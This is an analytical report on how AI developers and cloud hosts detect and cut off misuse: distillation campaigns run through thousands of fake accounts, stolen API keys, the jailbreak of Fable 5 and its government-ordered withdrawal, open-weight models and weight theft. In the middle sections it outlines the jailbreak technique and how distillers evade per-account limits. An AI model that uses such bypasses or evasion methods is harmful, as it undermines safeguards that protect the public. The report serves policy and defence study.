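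Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, reports the same reduction as 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. This isn't a detection rate, because Anthropic can presumably count only what known distillers obtain, and a campaign it hasn't noticed would not affect the figure. Some of its defences also work without detecting anyone. For example, Claude now summarises its internal reasoning, which makes the transcripts less useful for training another model.

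A provider might mistake a customer's automated tests for distillation. Cornelißen (2026), in *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden*, recounts a November 2026 Hacker News post in which an anonymous poster said Anthropic had accused their company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said that the company trained no models, and suspected that its automated tests, which ran every time it changed its AI settings, had prompted the accusation. The poster never published Anthropic's message or answered questions, so the story may be untrue. But repeated automated tests do send many similar prompts, as distillation does, and it is hard for a company to prove that it isn't training a model.

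### Stolen keys

Identity checks are least able to stop thieves who use a genuine customer's account. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) describes a group the company calls Storm-2139. Members collected login details that Microsoft's customers had left publicly exposed, used them to get into AI services and altered what the services would produce. They then resold access, with instructions for making harmful content, including sexual images of celebrities.

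Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in Virginia in December 2024 and got a court order to seize a website the group relied on. Some suspected members then wrote to Microsoft's lawyers, blaming one another. One message described a proxy (a relay for requests) with more than 3,500 users, though nobody seems to have confirmed that number. By February 2025 Microsoft had named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

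Microsoft explains how the lawsuit brought it more information, and the case is good evidence that a cloud company can investigate and disrupt such a group. But Microsoft does not explain how it first noticed the thefts, so the case is weak evidence that a cloud company's classifiers can find such a group. teiss reported signs that the group had also targeted OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI.

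Outside security firms have documented some of the later cases. Sysdig reported on an attacker who found AWS credentials in public storage, compromised 19 identities in the victim's account, ran models on Bedrock and started GPU servers for training. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that Pillar Security recorded about 35,000 attack sessions in December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign to find exposed AI systems and resell access to them.

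Anthropic's September 2026 report shows that thieves can use stolen keys for weeks. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took AI keys from several companies they had broken into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys, rotating among them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers' systems and did not break into its own.

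API keys are convenient for thieves partly because they reveal little about who is using them. As Graeber explains in *Artificial authentication*, a request to Azure OpenAI made with an API key carries no user identity, and the key doesn't expire until someone replaces it. The alternative, signing in through Microsoft's identity system, records which identity made each request. Without that information, a provider has to notice when an account's behaviour changes, which requires a record of its earlier behaviour. Customers can help by giving up keys where they can, which is one of the cheapest measures available to them.

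### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Thieves who steal a few keys try to look like the keys' owners, but distillers need far more traffic, so they try to look like many separate users. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Chinese companies had made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the three companies used proxy services that resell access. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with other customers' requests.

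By September, Anthropic was reporting campaigns by seven companies. Alibaba's alone involved about nine times as many exchanges as the three February campaigns together.

| Company | Exchanges counted | Period in 2026 | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | more than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 5,380 in one ten-day operation |
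| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | no figure |
| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 273 in one ten-day operation |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | more than 1,500 |

The other two, SenseTime and MiniMax, worked through resellers. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude, and MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

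The counts and attributions are Anthropic's own, and Anthropic competes with the companies it names. It describes the evidence in general terms. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in synchronised patterns. Details attached to Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff, and the timing of MiniMax's traffic matched its published product plans. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

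Linking accounts is important because a large operation can keep each account's use low. Alibaba used its accounts heavily, making nearly 3 million exchanges a day at its peak, or roughly 850 per account. But in the ten-day operation in the table, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude while averaging fewer than six requests per account per day. A limit on each account's use would never have caught Moonshot's operation.

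The case also makes it harder to say what a suspicious customer looks like. Moonshot's users thought they were talking to its Kimi model, and some were doing ordinary engineering work. Their prompts were genuine and would have looked that way, even though the accounts were false.

Rarity is less of a problem here than in the calculation above, because there are 3 million exchanges a day to detect. The difficulty is working out which accounts belong together before their operator replaces them. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved to another, and some accounts in that group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Anthropic therefore tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them all, instead of banning them one at a time.

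### Whether a hyperscaler could see what no developer sees

Some misuse is spread over several developers' models. Zhipu, for instance, wrote hacking challenges and used Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the solutions that another American developer's best model produced. It had first tried Anthropic's stronger Fable model but gave up because of the safeguards. Each developer's logs would have recorded half of the operation. A network of fake dating apps used Claude to keep conversations going across thousands of invented personas, and other developers' models to handle images and suggest quick replies.

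A hyperscaler that hosted all the models in such a scheme could in principle match the halves. But a developer can sometimes work out much of the pattern from the activity it can see, as Anthropic did when it described the other models' roles in both cases. Anthropic's report also doesn't show that either group bought all its models from one cloud. Its February disclosure describes proxy networks that spread Claude traffic over Anthropic's own API and several cloud platforms. A hyperscaler would see the part of such a network on its platform, along with any other models the accounts used there. Anthropic would see the traffic on its own servers but could not by itself see the text on Bedrock.

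No hyperscaler has publicly described looking for misuse by linking one customer's use of several developers' models. AWS came closest in April 2026, when it said it might run its classifiers on both Amazon's and other developers' models and use the results to identify recurring behaviour. That would let it add up an account's flags across models, but AWS didn't say it did so. Its later description, published for Europe in November, sets out separate rules for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and doesn't mention comparing them.

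AWS's published rules seem to allow the comparison. They permit automated detection of activity that breaks either AWS's terms or a developer's. They forbid AWS to share the stored text with developers, but the comparison wouldn't require that. Bedrock keeps each developer's models in separate deployment accounts that developers can't access, but AWS operates all of them, so the separation wouldn't prevent it from making the comparison. AWS's private contracts with the developers might be stricter. OpenAI may not want Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, to study how customers divide their work between OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

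Microsoft faces larger obstacles. It separates the text it stores for human review by customer resource, so it would have to combine records from different resources to follow a customer that used several. It could compare use of OpenAI's models with use of other models it runs itself, but it cannot see use of Claude in Foundry. In August, Google had full logs for Claude Fable, but for its own Gemini models it generally had only the prompts that looked suspicious, and it had none from some customers.

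The hyperscalers' more distinctive advantage may be that they see what customers do besides using models. In the case Sysdig reported, the public storage, the stolen identities, the Bedrock requests and the GPU servers were all on AWS. A model developer would have seen at most the requests. One of the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates used ten rented AWS servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys. Anthropic could see what this person asked Claude to do. Combining that with what AWS could see of the servers might have exposed the operation sooner than either company could alone, though nothing published shows that AWS noticed the servers.

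Companies can get some of the same benefit by exchanging signals. Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. It says that in some cases industry partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms helped confirm who was responsible. It also passed its findings about the dating apps to the developers of the other models. Companies can use network addresses and domain names to identify an attacker on another platform without sharing prompts.

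Such exchanges work best when they identify someone. In April, AWS allowed itself to give developers only anonymised figures from its classifiers. Anthropic could learn from those figures that jailbreak attempts against Claude on Bedrock had doubled, but not whether the people behind them also had accounts with Anthropic. In August, Google went further and required customers of Claude Fable 5 to let it share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. That would let Anthropic look for the same attacker on both companies' services, but those customers would lose some confidentiality.

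## Cutting off access

A provider that finds misuse can decline a single answer, switch the model off worldwide, or do something in between. Narrow measures require good evidence about who is doing what, while a worldwide shutdown requires almost none because it treats every user alike. In June 2026 Anthropic switched a model off worldwide to deal with a fault that it later fixed by declining individual answers.

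### From one request to every user

| Measure | Who can order it | Who carries it out | Speed | Who else is affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse a request | Developer or cloud company, by setting a rule in advance | Classifiers and the model itself | At once | Users whose harmless requests look similar |
| Limit the rate of requests | Company that runs the model | Its software | At once, after someone sets the limit | Everyone who shares the account |
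| Revoke a key | Customer, or the company that issued the key | Company that issued the key | Minutes | Every program that uses the same key |
| Suspend an account | Cloud company or developer, whichever holds the account | The same company | Same day, if it gives no warning | The customer's staff and users, and possibly its other cloud services |
| Remove a model from an account or region | Customer's administrator, cloud company or developer | Company that controls the login or runs the model | Hours or less | Staff who use the model for lawful work |
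| Withdraw a model from everyone | Developer, or a government through the developer; a cloud company, on its own service | Developer on its own servers; each cloud company on the servers it operates | Under five hours in June 2026 | Every user |

On Bedrock, the classifiers that come with Fable 5 can block a request before the model starts work or stop an answer halfway. AWS says the customer's program then receives an ordinary response marked as a refusal. The customer pays nothing for a request blocked before the model starts, but pays for any text generated before an answer is stopped. A weaker model can also answer instead. At launch, AWS said that harmful prompts about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or health would go to Claude Opus 4.8. The engineer with the mail server might therefore still get some help, but from a model less able to write the exploit.

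Rate limits work best against distillers, who need millions of exchanges, and do little to stop someone who needs one working exploit. Revoking a key works well when the key was stolen, because the owner can give its programs a new one and keep running them. It fails if the thief has gained other access to the account. The attacker in the Sysdig case controlled 19 identities, so losing one key would have made little difference.

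Suspending a company's whole AWS account can also shut down its website and payroll if they run from the same account as its AI models. AWS can instead suspend access only to Bedrock or to one model. If the customer is a reseller, even that narrower suspension cuts off all its clients.

Customers can also remove a model themselves. GitHub, a Microsoft company that resells Claude in its Copilot coding tool, left Fable 5 off for business customers until an administrator enabled it (GitHub, 2026). Removing a model from one cloud region may not stop misuse, because the region is where the cloud company processes a request, and the customer may be somewhere else. Bedrock first offered Fable 5 in Virginia and Stockholm, and removing it from Stockholm would not have stopped a customer in Paris from using it through Virginia.

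The US government has at least once asked for a single organisation to be cut off. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was giving selected organisations access to Mythos to find and repair flaws in their own software. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that officials asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company, and that a source close to Anthropic said it quickly did so. Other news accounts identified the company as South Korea's SK Telecom, which officials reportedly suspected of ties to China. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China. Nobody else lost access, because Anthropic had a list of the organisations using the model and could remove one.

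### Notice and appeal at AWS and Microsoft

Under its customer agreement, updated on 1 June, AWS (2026) can suspend a customer "immediately upon notice", so the notice can arrive at the same moment as the suspension. AWS must first reasonably conclude that the customer's use endangers someone's security, could create legal liability, could be fraudulent or seriously breaches the agreement. The customer still owes any fees AWS bills for the suspended period and gets no compensation under AWS's service guarantees. ConductAtlas' *Provision record* quotes the same suspension wording from the August version.

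AWS normally gives 30 days' notice before ending a contract. It can end one immediately if the problem that justified a suspension cannot be fixed or has lasted 30 days, or if AWS loses the partner that supplies the underlying technology. It can also do so to comply with the law or "requests of governmental entities". On its face, the word "requests" covers even an official's phone call with no legal demand behind it. Customers whose contracts end immediately also lose the usual 30 days to retrieve their data.

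AWS can also suspend a customer's access to one model or to all of Bedrock if the customer does not answer emailed questions about suspected misuse. An innocent company could lose access because its registered email address belongs to someone who has left.

A slower rule applies to forbidden material that a customer keeps on AWS, such as a finished exploit on a rented server. The May service terms (AWS, 2026) give the customer two business days after a notice to remove the material. AWS can act without prior notice if the material is illegal or threatens its services, or if a government asks. It must then tell the customer promptly, unless the law forbids that.

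According to Microsoft's July 2025 description, the company emails the customer once it has confirmed abuse of the OpenAI models it runs. Customers typically get a chance to explain or to fix the problem and prevent a repeat, but severe or recurring abuse can lead straight to suspension or termination. Microsoft's terms sound gentler than AWS's, but AWS's practice of asking questions narrows the difference.

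Neither company's abuse page describes a formal appeal, a deadline for a decision or any outside reviewer. A bank that spends millions on cloud services can call its account manager, but a start-up has to rely on its reply to the email.

### Three days of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday, 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Amazon researchers testing Fable 5 that week found a way around its safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit.

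Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding, according to Herrera and Nolan. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had a previously scheduled call with White House officials about another subject. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy mentioned the finding on the call, and that the officials encouraged him to take it to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy did so the same day, and also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models.

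Other reports make Amazon's warning look less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model, and adds that it was unclear whether the White House had requested the tests. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. Amazon has said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private.

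The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

The written directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). In the directive, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. At 9:26 p.m., AWS posted a notice on its status page, preserved in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). The notice said that Anthropic had asked AWS to revoke access to the two models "for all users in all regions" and that other models were unaffected. Fable 5 was offline by about 10 p.m., roughly four and a half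 hours after the directive arrived.

### Why Anthropic could not keep its American users

The directive applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States. Under the "deemed export" rule, American law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner on American soil as an export to that person's country. The directive therefore covered an Indian programmer in Seattle as well as one in Bangalore, and it also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone's access.

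The cloud companies could not have sorted users by nationality either. An AWS account requires a working email address and a means of payment. Even the most thorough know-your-customer check establishes who owns a business, but an American-owned bank with an American billing address may employ people from fifty countries. On Bedrock, AWS sees an account or a login, which may not correspond to one person. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they now needed internal controls on users' nationality.

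A narrower order might have worked. Anthropic already barred users in China, and it could probably have stopped serving other named countries or companies within hours, though not perfectly. The drafters instead chose a category that none of the companies involved had recorded. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood "on very shaky legal ground" because the powers it cited were never meant for models that people use over the internet.

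The cutoff hurt people with no connection to the dispute. Nolan cites Al Carns, a member of the UK parliament, as saying that British hospitals, companies and researchers had been using Fable 5. Customers could still use Anthropic's other models, so most could keep working, but they lost quality and convenience.

### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, gave the government's account on X that weekend. He wrote that a highly credible partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the government reluctantly issued the directive after Amodei refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed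 the fault or paused access.

Semafor reported that officials also acted because they suspected that a group linked to China had already used the technique. Semafor could not establish what evidence they had, and Anthropic said that the White House had not raised the matter with the company. Such use would be the best justification for acting within hours, but the claim has the weakest support of anything in the government's case because it rests on unnamed sources describing a suspicion.

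Anthropic accepted that the bypass existed but called it narrow. On 12 June it said that the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. It added that it had told the public at launch to expect some jailbreaks, and that testers inside and outside government had spent thousands of hours without finding one that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government about the release several times beforehand and heard no objection.

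Anthropic later tested the claim that other models could do the same. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could also write the one exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's smallest and cheapest line. If these findings are right, withdrawing Fable 5 barely reduced what an attacker who knew the technique could do.

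Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its statement on the day of the withdrawal had not mentioned the exploit code. But its claims are specific enough for others to check, and the government has published nothing comparable. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ordinarily ask. She thought the response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. The government may have worried less about this bypass than about what a second might reveal, because a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would expose the abilities of Mythos 5. An administration official told Axios that no other company's model had reached that level.

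### How the models came back

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday, 16 June, the talks had reached an impasse. Fable 5 was still offline on the evening of 18 June, when Herrera and Nolan described its future as "in limbo", although some aggregator sites say it returned that day.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The more dangerous version came back first because it had few users and the government could approve them by name. Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the general public on 1 July.

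As a technical remedy, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic said that the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Anthropic had already designed Fable 5's classifiers with what it calls a safety margin, which means they deliberately refuse many probably innocent requests in order to miss fewer dangerous ones. In Anthropic's view, Amazon's technique had got only into that margin. *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that within days users were complaining that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and more of their coding tasks.

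Anthropic also accepted conditions. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* lists three that Lutnick announced: Anthropic would search for security risks and deal with them, tell the government about malicious activity, and contribute to standards for later models. In its own, more detailed list, Anthropic promised designated agencies early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, so that they could test the models and their safeguards before release. It also promised to tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

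The promise to report misuse depends partly on the cloud companies. Anthropic can report what it sees on its own servers, but AWS now keeps the stored Fable traffic from Bedrock to itself, so Anthropic would first have to learn of misuse there from AWS.

The dispute had lasted so long partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a scoring system with four criteria:

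- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone could find out about it

Such a score might not have settled the argument. Based on Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two criteria, but it might score high on the last two, since asking a model to repair code requires no special skill. Officials and Anthropic could have agreed on all four scores and still disagreed about whether the total justified a shutdown.

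Bedrock restored service quickly. Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) records a successful request at 3:50 p.m. Tokyo time on 1 July (2:50 a.m. in Washington). AWS now listed the model in five regions, up from two in June, but requests through its worldwide routing option still failed. GitHub announced the same day that Fable 5 was back in Copilot, in a post that TraeAI (2026) reproduces.

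The restoration dates for the other two clouds, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, are less certain. On 30 June Anthropic promised to restore access on both as quickly as possible, and *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that both followed soon after 1 July. A Google Cloud forum post announcing another Claude model said that Fable 5 would be "returning soon". Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) include the model's arrival on 9 June but not its withdrawal three days later, so a customer who relied on them would have had no explanation for why the model stopped answering. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* (2026), a feed of the same notes up to mid-August, has no entry for the model's return.

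The government took a less disruptive approach to OpenAI's next release. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, and the model went on general sale in July. Restricting a model before launch may delay customers, but it doesn't break anything they have already built.

### Amazon as tester and as host

Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak by typing prompts into the model. No published account suggests that they noticed a customer using it, or that AWS's records of Bedrock traffic helped them find it. Any capable security team with a paid account could have found it too. Amazon's size mattered afterwards, because its chief executive was already due to speak to the White House and officials considered the company credible.

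Traffic monitoring could have helped establish whether anyone else had used the technique. Anthropic required 30 days' retention for Fable 5 partly to investigate jailbreaks, and on 12 June the records covered the whole period since the model's public release. They were the obvious place to test the suspicion about a Chinese group. But a search would have been difficult because honest programmers constantly ask AI models to read their code and fix the mistakes. Investigators would have needed some other clue, such as a list of suspect accounts or network addresses.

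On the evening of the withdrawal, AWS cut off access to the model in Bedrock at Anthropic's request. The directive was addressed to Anthropic, which could switch off its own servers, including those behind Claude Platform on AWS and Claude in Microsoft Foundry. Anthropic could not do the same in Bedrock, because AWS operates the copies of the model there. AWS did not need to read any prompts or examine any accounts before complying.

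The same division of labour would be a weakness if a cloud company were slow or unwilling. AWS had every reason to cooperate in June, and its customer agreement allowed it to act quickly. AWS normally promises 12 months' notice before discontinuing an important function, but not when it has to comply with the law or deal with an emergency. Mythos 5 was also only a limited preview on Bedrock, and AWS can end a preview at any time.

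Amazon could presumably have stopped selling Fable 5 on its own, but it didn't, and the model stayed on Bedrock for about a day after Jassy warned the Treasury Secretary about it. Perhaps Amazon thought the danger was too small to justify breaking customers' systems, or did not want to act alone against a company in which it had invested at least $13 billion. Removing the model from Bedrock would have had a limited effect anyway, because customers could have bought it from Google or Anthropic, and only Anthropic could have it withdrawn everywhere at once.

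### Microsoft and an Israeli military unit

Microsoft had cut off access much more narrowly nine months earlier, and took far longer to do it. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence agency, was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale. Microsoft, whose terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, announced a review on 15 August and hired an outside law firm to help.

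On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had disabled particular subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services, for a unit within Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other products and to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

Smith said that Microsoft's privacy commitments to customers prevented it from looking at the ministry's stored content. The reviewers worked from the company's business records, such as accounts, internal documents and staff messages. These showed how much Azure storage the ministry was using in the Netherlands and that it was using AI services, which supported parts of the Guardian's report. They could not show what the recordings contained. Smith thanked the newspaper and acknowledged that its sources had information Microsoft could not have obtained in its review.

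Press reporting therefore prompted the decision. An earlier review, described by Microsoft in May 2025, had found no evidence that the Israeli military was using the company's technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft had the storage bills all along, but their significance became clear only with the reporters' allegation, because a bill for a very large archive looks much the same whether the archive holds intercepted calls or television programmes.

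The case is only partly comparable with June 2026, since it mostly concerned storage and the customer was a state body with a known identity. But it shows that a hyperscaler can cut off part of one customer's service based on billing records and outside information, without reading any content and without a government order. No other customer lost service. The process was slow, with seven weeks between the first article and the announcement. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the recordings, as much as 8,000 terabytes, out of the Netherlands within days of that article. According to the newspaper's intelligence sources, the unit planned to put them on Amazon Web Services.

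## Misuse that does not pass through a hyperscaler

If Unit 8200 did move its recordings to Amazon, Microsoft's decision changed little except which company stored them. Someone who misuses an AI model can also avoid going through a hyperscaler by buying access from the developer or running an open-weight model. More rarely, they may use stolen weights or work for the company that trained the model.

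### Buying directly from the developer

Direct sales are the easiest of these routes to cover, because the developer holds the account, the payment details and the text. About half of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside Amazon's and Google's clouds. Anthropic's distillation cases show that it can link and close thousands of accounts without a cloud company's help.

When misuse does not pass through a hyperscaler, no second company has a reason to look for it. A developer might enforce its rules less strictly against a large customer, and outsiders would have trouble noticing. An auditor could test for this without reading any real customer's prompts, by opening accounts under invented identities and sending requests that ought to lead to suspension.

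Someone turned away by one seller can try the other. If OpenAI closes the account of the engineer with the mail server, they can ask for GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock, and AWS will have no reason to refuse unless OpenAI has passed on a name or other identifying detail.

### Weights that anyone can download

On 4 November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model so far. Moonshot could delete the files from its site, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded them, and any of those people can post another copy. The model runs without contacting Moonshot, so Moonshot has no key to revoke. Amazon is in the same position with Ergo, an open-weight model it released on 1 December, even though it can withdraw any model from Bedrock within hours.

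The UK government's AI Security Institute explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that monitoring, classifiers and bans don't survive the publication of a model's weights, because they all depend on controlling access. Refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is released with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can often undo it.

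Testers have seldom needed to go that far. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, AISI got past the refusals with a few repeated attempts. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found that GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), refused none of its offensive hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop exploits.

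A cloud company that hosts such a model still has some control. If it runs the model as a managed service, it can add its own classifier and suspend accounts. If it only rents out the server, it can at least switch the machine off.

Most people who want to use the best open-weight models will need a host, because those models are so large. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) gives the size of the earlier Kimi K3 as 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and describes the new model as built on the same base. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights would take up 1.4 terabytes and need the memory of 18 H100 chips. A criminal would probably rent those chips, and a know-your-customer check could catch a false identity, although neoclouds have less money for such checks than hyperscalers do.

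People can run weaker models without a hosting company. *Open-weight models*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the performance of frontier models within a year or less. When someone runs one of these models at home, no company can check what they do with it.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

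Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months overall and by six to seven months in cybersecurity, though the two figures come from different tests of different models.

The first figure comes from Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, which used the Artificial Analysis Progress Index to put models from different years on one scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days before Kimi's weights came out. By 3 December the gap was 93 days, because on this measure it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*,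 had found a similar average lag in May with a different index.

The cybersecurity figure comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), which uses an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many hacking tests. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives the scores. In October, the best open-weight model was Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which scored 160. That put it between GPT-5.4, released in March (157), and GPT-5.5, released in April (162). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some scores are based on only a few tests.

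Lee and Barry published their comparison before Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights were available. AISI has since tested that model on three simulated networks, which it had to break into and move through on its own. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that it did about as well as Mythos 5, although neither model completed the hardest network. Less than five months after the US government had Mythos 5 withdrawn, anyone could download a model about as good at this kind of attack.

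That result fits the gap of four to seven months that AISI measured in July, when it compared open and closed models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. However, the measured gap depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found open models four to six months behind on public benchmarks but eight to ten months behind on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

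For a criminal, what a model will agree to do matters more than how it scores on the indexes. If Fable 5.2 refuses to write the mail-server exploit and Kimi K3.1 Pro agrees, the open-weight model is more useful for that purpose. Good safeguards on closed models can therefore make open-weight models more attractive to the people whose requests they block.

### What Moonshot left out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

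Moonshot tried to keep some of the dangerous knowledge out of the model's weights, a safeguard that doesn't depend on anyone controlling access to the model. During development, the company noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software. According to Maier, Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

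Moonshot then tested the model on recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model got the source code, the finished program and a short hint. It had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose, with the software's defences switched on. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81%. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, adds Moonshot's scores for two other open-weight models: 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

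The removal doubled the model's failure rate, from about 10% of tasks to about 20%. But it reversed only a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, and an attacker who needs one working exploit would hardly notice. Skill at exploiting software seems to come largely from skill at programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. Unlike a classifier, the safeguard can't be switched off, though someone with enough chips and a collection of exploits could, with effort, train some of the missing ability back in.

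Moonshot also aims not to publish weights that are better at hacking than the most capable existing models, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), a Reuters story. This rule permits more dangerous releases each time the closed models improve. A government could set a fixed limit instead, but it would have to act before the weights are published. In October China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, and such rules might one day cover weights.

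### Stolen weights

A thief who copies a closed model's weights can use it as freely as an open-weight model, without waiting several months for open-weight models to catch up. The classifiers that screen requests on Bedrock are separate programs, so they wouldn't come with the weights. Neither the developer nor a cloud company could then check what the thief or the thief's customers asked the model to do.

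The useful checks therefore come before the theft, and the company that hosts the weights can do as much as the developer. Weights are much larger than the text a server usually sends to customers, so the host can slow a theft by limiting outgoing traffic. If a closed model were as large as Kimi K3, copying its weights over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about three hours. At a hundredth of that speed, copying would take 13 days, which would give the host's security staff a much better chance of noticing. The limit would not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

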